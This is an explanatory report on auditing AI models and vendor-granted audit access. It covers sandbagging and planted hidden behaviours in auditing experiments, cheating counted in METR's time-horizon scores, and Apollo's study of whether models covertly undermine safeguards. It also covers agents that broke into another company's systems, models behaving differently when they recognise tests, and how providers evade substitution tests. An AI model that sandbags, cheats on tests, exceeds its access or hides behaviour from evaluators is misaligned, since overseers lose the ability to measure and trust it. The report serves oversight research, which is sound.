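In the first phase, the auditors missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. Guessing would have classified two or three models correctly on average. Training access then helped the auditors find the model they had missed, but studying the same models a second time and having more hours may also have helped. The phases also don't compare black-box with white-box access, since the auditors could examine activations from the start.

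Training on a single worked example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so the auditors couldn't rely on it to identify the sandbaggers. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do could still benefit from being able to train it.

### Success rates by tool and access

*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers could repeat each search. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, self-promotion and a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to teach the model not to confess it, producing 56 models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's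 ten final guesses described the behaviour.

The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In some runs, it also controlled the raw prompt and could write the start of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside a conversation. The last two techniques came from the study by Marks and colleagues. In some of these runs, a helper model wrote many different prompts and collected the results.

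| Tools | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Chat and records of automated test conversations | Messages and system prompts | 30.9% |
| Raw-prompt techniques, without the helper | Control over the raw prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Starting the model's answer, with the helper | Control over the raw prompt | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the helper | Control over the raw prompt | 53.2% |
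| Continuing plain text, with the helper | Control over the raw prompt | 58.0% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Control over the raw prompt made a difference only when the agent also had the helper model to exploit it. When the agent could continue plain text but had no helper, it did not use the technique in two-thirds of its runs. The results therefore reflect how the agent used its access as much as the access itself.

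Sheshadri and colleagues class the raw-prompt techniques as black-box because they use only the model's outputs. But an ordinary chat API may not allow these techniques, since it usually adds the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. An auditor of a closed model could therefore need audit access to use the most effective tools in this experiment, though that access would not have to expose weights or activations.

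The benefit of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34 per cent on models trained on example conversations and given the same weaker training. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points for both kinds of model.

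One target criticised proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, it succeeded in eight. With an activation oracle, a second model trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. Two of the helper-assisted techniques each succeeded in 15. Another target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent identify this behaviour. It got its clue from having the model write the user's next message, which produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

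Extra evidence could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable investigator might use the same evidence better, so white-box tools won't necessarily always score low.

These success rates come from targets that all had a planted behaviour, so no false-alarm rate could be measured, and the agent had ten guesses. The rates are therefore not the power of a test in the sense used for model substitution. An auditor who had to make one public accusation would need a much stricter standard.

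Background information can matter more than any tool. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to favour a particular party in narrow circumstances, then gave auditors different levels of information about them. At the three lowest levels, five black-box techniques failed to detect the loyalty in any trained model, even when the auditors knew what activated it. At the highest level, automated conversations brought out the behaviour in 40 to 70 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model. But one model without the training also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its transcripts, so detection at that level carried a serious risk of false alarms.

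### How closely planted behaviours resemble real ones

Researchers have to plant behaviours because nobody has a list of commercial models' hidden behaviours to check an audit against. A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a fault that emerged during ordinary training could be spread more widely. A planted behaviour may also be harder to find, because the researchers have trained the model to conceal it. Taylor and colleagues make this point about their own models, which would best represent those of a developer that set out to deceive its evaluators.

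Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. On average, these models kept 85.7 per cent of the original model's conversation score, and scored 46.7 per cent on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. Wang, Bau and Wallace avoided most of this loss by training the same rules into fresh copies with a gentler method.

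The damage may affect which auditing tools look useful. The logit lens, one of the simplest white-box tools, shows which words a model would predict partway through its calculation. It improved most on the retrained models that had recovered the most general ability. In a second set of 19 models, the correlation between general knowledge and the logit lens's success was 0.76. The training method affects both the damage and the tool's success, so this doesn't prove that damage causes the tool to fail. But the logit lens's poor results in *AuditBench* are not enough to conclude that it would also fail on an undamaged commercial model.

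Some planted behaviours are more realistic than others. Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained medical models with biases that a real medical model might absorb from its data, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. The flattery in *AuditBench* resembles the sycophancy that an update introduced in GPT-4o in April 2025, and the agent found it reliably through chat alone. Access beyond the API is more likely to matter for behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, but planted versions of such behaviour are harder to compare with anything known from a deployed model.

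### Deeper access in evaluations of commercial models

Access to raw reasoning affected how METR interpreted its tests of GPT-5 in 2025. A low score on a difficult task could mean that the model lacked the ability or was deliberately underperforming, and a high score could mean that it had cheated. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge strategic underperformance unlikely and detected many cases of cheating. Customers receive a summary of the reasoning, which could have left out the relevant passages.

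METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist, and the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. It took the same approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model for programming, basing its assessment on test results, reasoning traces and OpenAI's assertions about, for example, expected capabilities and pressures during training. These assertions are useful because no test could supply the information, but they make part of the conclusion depend on the company being evaluated.

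How METR counted cheating had a much larger effect on the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if attempts METR classified as cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts the test.

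An evaluator who couldn't recognise the cheating could have reported the higher figure as a genuine ability. METR had the raw reasoning for this model too, which plausibly helped, as it had with GPT-5. Some cheating is also visible in a model's actions, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure what the reasoning alone contributed. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

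The UK's AI Security Institute had broader access when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse between May and August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off particular safeguards so that the institute could test others separately. Casper and colleagues say black-box access prevents this kind of separate testing.

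UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its product, its enforcement and its classifiers in response. OpenAI says some of these weaknesses would have been much harder to find without the access. UK AISI also says that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI describes a parallel test with ordinary access, so it is unknown how many weaknesses the institute would have missed.

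The access also changes what the findings mean. OpenAI had disabled its system for banning suspicious accounts during the tests. The institute thought that, by the end of the work, anyone attempting the same thing on the public service would probably have been noticed and banned. Its reports therefore show that particular safeguards had weaknesses, but they don't establish how likely it was that an ordinary customer could have exploited them, since that depends on the disabled protections.

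## Who grants audit access and on what terms

Vendors decide who gets audit access and largely set the conditions. An auditor who can't or won't negotiate access can still test a model through an ordinary account, under the terms that apply to every customer.

### Testing under a customer's terms

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, which covered its API, prohibited model extraction (copying a model by collecting its answers) and attempts to discover the underlying components of its systems. On a plain reading, an auditor who sends the same prompts to two endpoints and compares the answers does neither. OpenAI could more easily object to an auditor estimating an undisclosed temperature or inferring the length of a hidden system prompt, because the temperature setting and the prompt are arguably components of its systems.

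A vendor that objects to an audit can suspend the auditor's account without going to court. The auditor then can't retest an endpoint that failed the first time, and any hourly monitoring stops. Automated enforcement might also suspend an auditor whom nobody at the company wanted to stop, because thousands of near-identical requests can look like an attempt to copy a model.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith research, and asks the companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it protects those researchers' accounts from suspension.

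An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and the two may send identical prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or at least offer a proper appeal after a suspension. This is less of a concern for tests of sampling settings or model identity, because a request to name an animal in one word is harmless whoever sends it.

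*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the proposal beyond security holes to many other kinds of flaw. It called for standard flaw reports, company disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing a report to every company affected. The shared system would suit faults in open-weight models, because several hosts may be running the same model at once.

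OpenAI already had a narrower safe harbour. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, as it stood in April 2023, OpenAI treated good-faith security research as authorised under US anti-hacking law. It promised not to sue over accidental breaches of the policy and waived any of its terms that would interfere with the research. In return, researchers had to stay within the systems OpenAI listed and keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of a report.

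This protection fits an audit of stated settings poorly. A wrong token count or an undisclosed change of model isn't obviously a security vulnerability, so the waiver might not apply. An auditor who relied on it would have to let the audited company decide when customers could learn of the problem. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours for auditing as well as safety research, but only for auditors who follow established good practice, so that careless ones remain liable.

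### OpenAI's four agreements

Access beyond the standard terms usually comes through a one-off contract. Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees these contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes these tests as open-ended, with teams using their own methods. Most such testing took place shortly before a release.

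In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in an essay on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports who is paid.

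| Organisation | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide | Paid by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some staff | Yes |
| Goodfire | Unwanted behaviour that develops during training | Internal models and systems, which it studies with its own tools | Yes |
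| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No, but it may accept computing or API credits |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some staff | No, but it may accept computing or API credits |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The two organisations intend to follow it in early 2027 with about eight more weeks and broader access.

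METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the selected training run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

None of the four assessments covers sampling settings, the routing of customers' requests or billing. Apollo will receive reasoning traces from training runs and use them to find out whether a model's plans to subvert its safeguards would be detectable. None of its tasks involves comparing token counts with customers' bills.

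OpenAI says it monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, a claim customers can't check. A second METR assessment could come closer to testing it. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to test whether OpenAI's monitors recognise dangerous behaviour, but they had not settled the scope by mid-November. The results would be evidence about the Astra claim only if the test included the monitors OpenAI runs on customers' traffic.

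Access to training records can also change how an auditor interprets a test score. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, on tests of whether models resist being shut down. He argues that an evaluator needs training records to find out whether a developer trained the model to do well on the test.

### Who may speak to the auditors

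OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee raises confidential information relevant to the research, Apollo has to break off the conversation and go through OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside teams.

The case against these rules is that auditors use interviews to find out what they have overlooked. Suppose OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week. The engineer who noticed might not be on the list, and Apollo wouldn't know whom to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. Those messages would be another way to find the engineer.

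OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It says embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Employees may be cautious even when the rules allow them to talk. According to TecnoAndroid, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. thezvi argues that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from cooperating with outsiders.

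One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors still had to bargain for small improvements in access after Altman's public commitment.

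Judging by the published terms, the critics are right about the promise. An OpenAI employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague, and isn't normally confined to a list of agreed questions. The agreements may still produce useful work. If Apollo finds a model undermining its safeguards, that evidence stands however little else Apollo saw. The limits matter more if it finds nothing, because readers then have to consider what might have been in the material it didn't receive.

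### Redactions and attestations

Apollo will publish two reports, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential material from the reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. It may not withhold information or request redactions simply because the information is unfavourable.

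Outsiders will find that last condition hard to check, because the same fact can be both unfavourable and confidential. A record showing that a monitor misses a certain kind of behaviour would embarrass OpenAI and could also help an attacker. Even if OpenAI withheld the record in good faith because of the security risk, readers would lose the evidence. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

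Another rule covers what Apollo learns in conversation. It would apply, for example, if an authorised employee told the team about the monitor that was off for a week.

1. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records it has. If it finds the gap there, it has established the fact independently and may publish it, subject to redaction.
2. If the records don't settle the matter, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true.
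3. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the employee said. It can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and how this limits its conclusions.

The rule protects readers from office rumour and gives OpenAI a reason to think carefully before refusing. But it also lets a company keep an employee's account of a problem out of a report if no document confirms it. Apollo objected to the limits on supporting evidence and argued that evaluators should be able to share results with a suitable outside audience even if the developer tries to prevent it.

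Transluce is more restricted because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Infobae, the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will have access to full reports and can speak to the assessors directly. This means someone other than the company's managers can read the redacted parts, but the committee still belongs to the organisation under review.

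### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic describes access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to staff. They could also check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, a check that thezvi notes is missing from all four of OpenAI's assessments.

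Anthropic's description of access is fuller than OpenAI's, but it is a statement of intent. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that many details were still being worked out and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI's terms are narrower, but outsiders can compare them with what happens in practice.

Accenture also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to promote wider use of Claude to companies, with training on the model for about 30,000 Accenture staff. On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. They asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their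 findings. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they also asked that evaluators not be owned or controlled by AI companies.

Accenture appears to fail the first of those conditions. That gives readers good reason to want the evidence behind Faculty's findings, though it doesn't mean the findings will be biased. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so other evaluators could check some of the same claims. Accenture also plans to do similar work for other developers, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports.

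Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the matter is urgent, but that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds.

Although METR refuses payment, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors, whoever pays them, disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose standard contracts to make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

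### The dispute over publication

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

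To keep evaluators from taking trade secrets to a competitor, the companies discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Staff could be less willing to speak freely with a colleague watching, and the ban would leave fewer evaluators able to compare practices across companies.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship.

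OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Evaluators can therefore word their own conclusions, but the company still decides which facts count as confidential. That decision can matter a lot, because the wording of a contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

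Earlier agreements gave testers more freedom to publish findings about models that were already public. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that outside testers could publish freely on deployed models but needed its approval for results obtained before release. A customer who finds that an endpoint ignores the temperature setting can publish the evidence without revealing any secrets. An embedded auditor could reach a more certain answer by reading the sampler's code, but might have to leave that evidence out of the published report.

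The non-profits METR and Redwood Research expected to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

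OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

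Even with a right to publish, an evaluator has a reason to be tactful as long as the company can choose whether to invite it back. METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, and METR approved the final summary, but Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it first, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### The White House accord

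In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and the signatories didn't specify how outsiders should carry out the reviews. A company could therefore claim to comply while choosing the evaluator, the questions and the publication terms.

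OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four agreements. In the passage that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes, OpenAI says it has committed to independent assessments of its safety controls. A hidden system prompt might count as a safety control if it contained safety instructions, but a temperature setting or a token count would not.

### What the law can compel

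Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can audit a general-purpose model without the provider's consent. It can first require the provider to hand over documents. It can then evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

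An expert with the source code could check a sampler or a billing system, but the Commission needs a legal ground to request the code. The Act requires providers to give technical documentation to firms that build products on their models. This must cover matters such as the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the instructions needed to integrate the model. A false statement that customers can set the temperature might count as a fault in those instructions. The required contents don't include reasoning-token counts or the accuracy of reasoning summaries. A private auditor can't use the Commission's powers and can only bring evidence to its attention.

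Outside evaluators get more access under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter agreed to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. This includes the version with the fewest safety measures and, where available, the models' written reasoning (chains of thought). A company can withhold access to a model if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

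The code also contains a safe harbour much like the one Longpre and colleagues had proposed. Signatories may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days.

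The code gives evaluators the clearest published right to see a model's raw reasoning, but signatories grant it for the study of systemic risk. An evaluator could use it to examine whether a model conceals dangerous plans. The same access would let the evaluator check reasoning-token counts, but the code doesn't oblige a company to share raw reasoning with someone who only wants to check a bill. The safe harbour protects evaluators to whom a company has given access, so it may not cover a researcher with an ordinary account.

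California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to give evaluators access. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages it. This rule could cover a false claim that a safety monitor was running, but almost certainly not one about temperature or the number of reasoning tokens.

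## Making sure that auditors and the public are served the same system

OpenAI will give Apollo Research selected models and training checkpoints, while customers use whatever system is behind OpenAI's public API. Apollo's findings apply to those customers only if the two systems are the same. Special access makes this harder to establish because the vendor knows which requests come from the auditor. The vendor could deliberately treat those requests differently, or the systems could become different by accident, for example if an update reaches the public servers first.

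### How recognition hides substitution

Suppose a host sends 10 per cent of ordinary requests to a cheaper model. It recognises 80 per cent of an auditor's requests and answers those honestly, but treats the rest like any others. In 200 requests, the auditor should expect this many substituted answers:

200 × 0.10 × (1 - 0.80) = 4

Without recognition, the number would be 20. The auditor would therefore put the substitution rate at about 2 per cent instead of 10.

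Recognition reduces the test's power even more. Suppose the auditor can identify every substituted answer and flags the host if there are more than eight, the highest threshold in the *API-TAIL* experiments. The test would catch the host more than 99 per cent of the time without recognition, but only about 2 per cent of the time with it. Sending 1,000 requests would bring the expected number of substituted answers back to 20, but a longer audit is also easier to recognise. If the host recognised every audit request, sending more would not help.

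Some recent methods estimate the share of answers that come from a substitute model, instead of only testing for substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one that needs only the returned text and estimates how many requests an audit will take. *SLICE* (2026) estimates this share with an interval that stays valid as the auditor adds requests. It uses prompts that ask for random output, because models differ in which "random" answers they give most often. In its test of two models, their answers barely overlapped, so a single reply was strong evidence of which model had written it.

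The researchers simulated the routing themselves, so no host was trying to spot the prompts. A real host could easily recognise repeated requests for a random number and route them differently, and the auditor's estimate of the rate would then be precise but wrong. Zhu and colleagues warn that any test that relies on unusual queries has this problem.

### Which tests a dishonest provider can evade

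Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined four ways for a provider to hide a substitution:

- It can serve a quantized version of the model, meaning one with its weights stored at lower precision.
- It can mix answers from the real model and a substitute at random.
- It can recognise benchmark questions, for example by comparing them with published ones, and send only those to the real model.
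- It can withhold information such as log-probabilities.

The table shows how five kinds of test performed against the first three. "Would" marks conclusions the researchers reached by argument rather than experiment.

| Test | Quantized to 8 bits | Random mixing | Special treatment of known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on each version's answers | Failed | Not tested | Not tested |
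| Asking the model what it is | Failed | Not tested | Would fail |
| MMD test | Failed on smaller models, did better on 70B models | Failed at 20% substitution | Not tested |
| Benchmark scores | Mostly failed | Would be less reliable still | Would fail |
| Log-probabilities | Would work, given a reference model | Not tested | Would fail if the provider returned genuine ones |

The classifiers did no better than guessing at distinguishing the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. Their accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, although similar classifiers in earlier work had reached about 98 per cent on different models. When the researchers asked models about themselves, the answers included the family or developer but gave the right size or precision less than 5 per cent of the time. A system prompt stating that the model was Llama made even the family name unreliable.

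On smaller models, the MMD test detected the 8-bit version less than 20 per cent of the time, even when that version supplied every answer. On the 70B models, the detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate, when the 8-bit version supplied a fifth of the answers. Benchmark scores were also too close to tell the versions apart. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8. On difficult science questions, the 8-bit version did better, with 33.2 per cent against 29.6. A provider that keeps its temperature secret can also attribute a low score to that setting rather than to a different model version.

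An 8-bit version of a model behaves almost like the original, so these experiments don't show that the tests would miss a much smaller model. The researchers also didn't build a provider that recognises benchmarks. Their argument is still convincing for any fixed set of published questions, since a provider can store them, but it is less convincing for a test that sends new, ordinary-looking prompts.

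Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the best evidence available from software, but found that these vary somewhat between honest set-ups. They conclude that no software-only method works reliably against a determined provider. They prefer trusted hardware, which can prove what program is running even if the provider knows who is asking.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison quotes, included a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's comparisons of models' answers. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download.

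LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which, according to The Decoder, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and added the released model to the leaderboard. That model came 32nd, according to a post on X included in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

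Meta had partly disclosed the difference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But nothing there indicated that the results didn't apply to the freely available model. Even a fair test could have misled anyone choosing a model to download.

Because Meta had released the public version's weights, LMArena could compare that version with the one Meta had submitted. If Meta had kept both versions closed, LMArena would have had to access the public version through an ordinary account to make the comparison.

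### Vendors that recognise tests and models that do

A vendor can recognise an auditor's account or prompts and serve the auditor a different system from the one the public uses. A model might also recognise a test from the text alone and behave differently, without any action by the vendor. The audit would then be misleading even though the auditor and the public were using the same system.

Suppose a model flatters users in 30 per cent of ordinary conversations but in only 5 per cent of those that it identifies as tests. If it identifies 90 per cent of the auditor's conversations as tests, the auditor will find flattery in this share of them:

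0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.075

The auditor would get the same 7.5 per cent through an audit endpoint and an ordinary account, so neither comparing the two nor proving that the weights were identical would reveal the problem. The auditor would need more realistic prompts, records of real conversations, or the model's hidden reasoning, which METR used when it tested GPT-5.

### Ways to connect an audit to the public service

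The remaining remedies address differences between the systems that the auditor and the public use. They provide different kinds of evidence.

| Remedy | What a pass shows | What the auditor has to trust | Does it work with closed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced requests | The answers fit the claimed model | The vendor didn't recognise the requests | Yes, with a trusted endpoint as reference |
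| Comparing the audit and public endpoints | Both answered these prompts alike | The vendor didn't recognise the public requests | Yes |
| Published hash of the weights | The files match those the vendor named | These files answer the public's requests | Yes, if an auditor can inspect them |
| Attestation by trusted hardware | A known program answered, using weights with a known hash | The chip maker and the program | Yes |
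| Recomputing the answer | The claimed model would have given nearly the same answer | The auditor's own copy and the seed | Only if the vendor shares the weights |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced the answer | The cryptography and the checking software | Yes, if the proof hides the weights |

Auditors can already send unannounced requests. The stronger forms of evidence are much less available for closed models.

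### Unannounced requests

An auditor can open ordinary accounts, pay the normal price and send prompts like those of other customers. In the example above, if this reduced the share of recognised requests from 80 to 20 per cent, the auditor would expect 16 substituted answers in 200 instead of four. However, the auditor is bound by the vendor's standard terms and gets no more information than other customers.

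An auditor with access to both the audit endpoint and the public one can send the same prompts to each and apply an equality test. The test doesn't need the model's weights, so it works for closed models. Both endpoints should use the same settings, and the audit endpoint should run the ordinary version of the model. UK AISI, for example, also received versions with some protections removed, which would probably behave differently.

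A host that recognises the auditor's ordinary accounts can defeat this comparison too. Suppose it recognises most of them, so the public endpoint returns only four substituted answers in 200 and the audit endpoint returns none in 200. If the endpoints were the same, all four substituted answers would still come from the public one about 6 per cent of the time, so a test at the usual 5 per cent level would not detect the difference. A pass also can't show that the model is the one named, as with any comparison against a reference that the vendor supplies.

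### Hashes and trusted hardware

A vendor could publish a hash of its weights, and an auditor could check it against the files it examined. Anyone can do this for an open-weight model. The check takes almost no computation, and an accidental match between different files is practically impossible. But the hash doesn't show that the public service uses those files. Cai and colleagues built a service to show this, using trusted execution environments in both the processor and the graphics chip. Even the computer's owner can't alter these environments.

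1. The provider starts the model's software in a protected virtual machine. The processor hashes the core of the operating system as it loads, and a start-up program then checks the disk.
2. The model's software checks the hash of the weights and creates an encryption key that identifies this particular machine.
3. The hardware signs a report of what it has measured. This is the attestation.
4. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected ones, and uses the key to connect. The provider can't secretly send the request to another machine without breaking that connection.

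The software has to be open for inspection, but the weights can stay private. For a closed model, the attestation shows only that the model's name always refers to the same files. An auditor could test the model on a machine that provides this attestation and publish the hash of the weights in the audit report. Customers who saw the same hash would know that the audit covered the weights they were using, and an update to the weights would change the hash.

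In a test with Llama 3 8B on one H100 graphics chip, the protection slowed the service by about 3 per cent, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, when it handled 64 simultaneous requests. With one request at a time, the slowdown was about 15 per cent. Larger models run across many chips, so the slowdown could be different for them.

The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider's word. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), that means trusting the maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets indirectly, for example from timing. The method also depends on particular chips, and Song says it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

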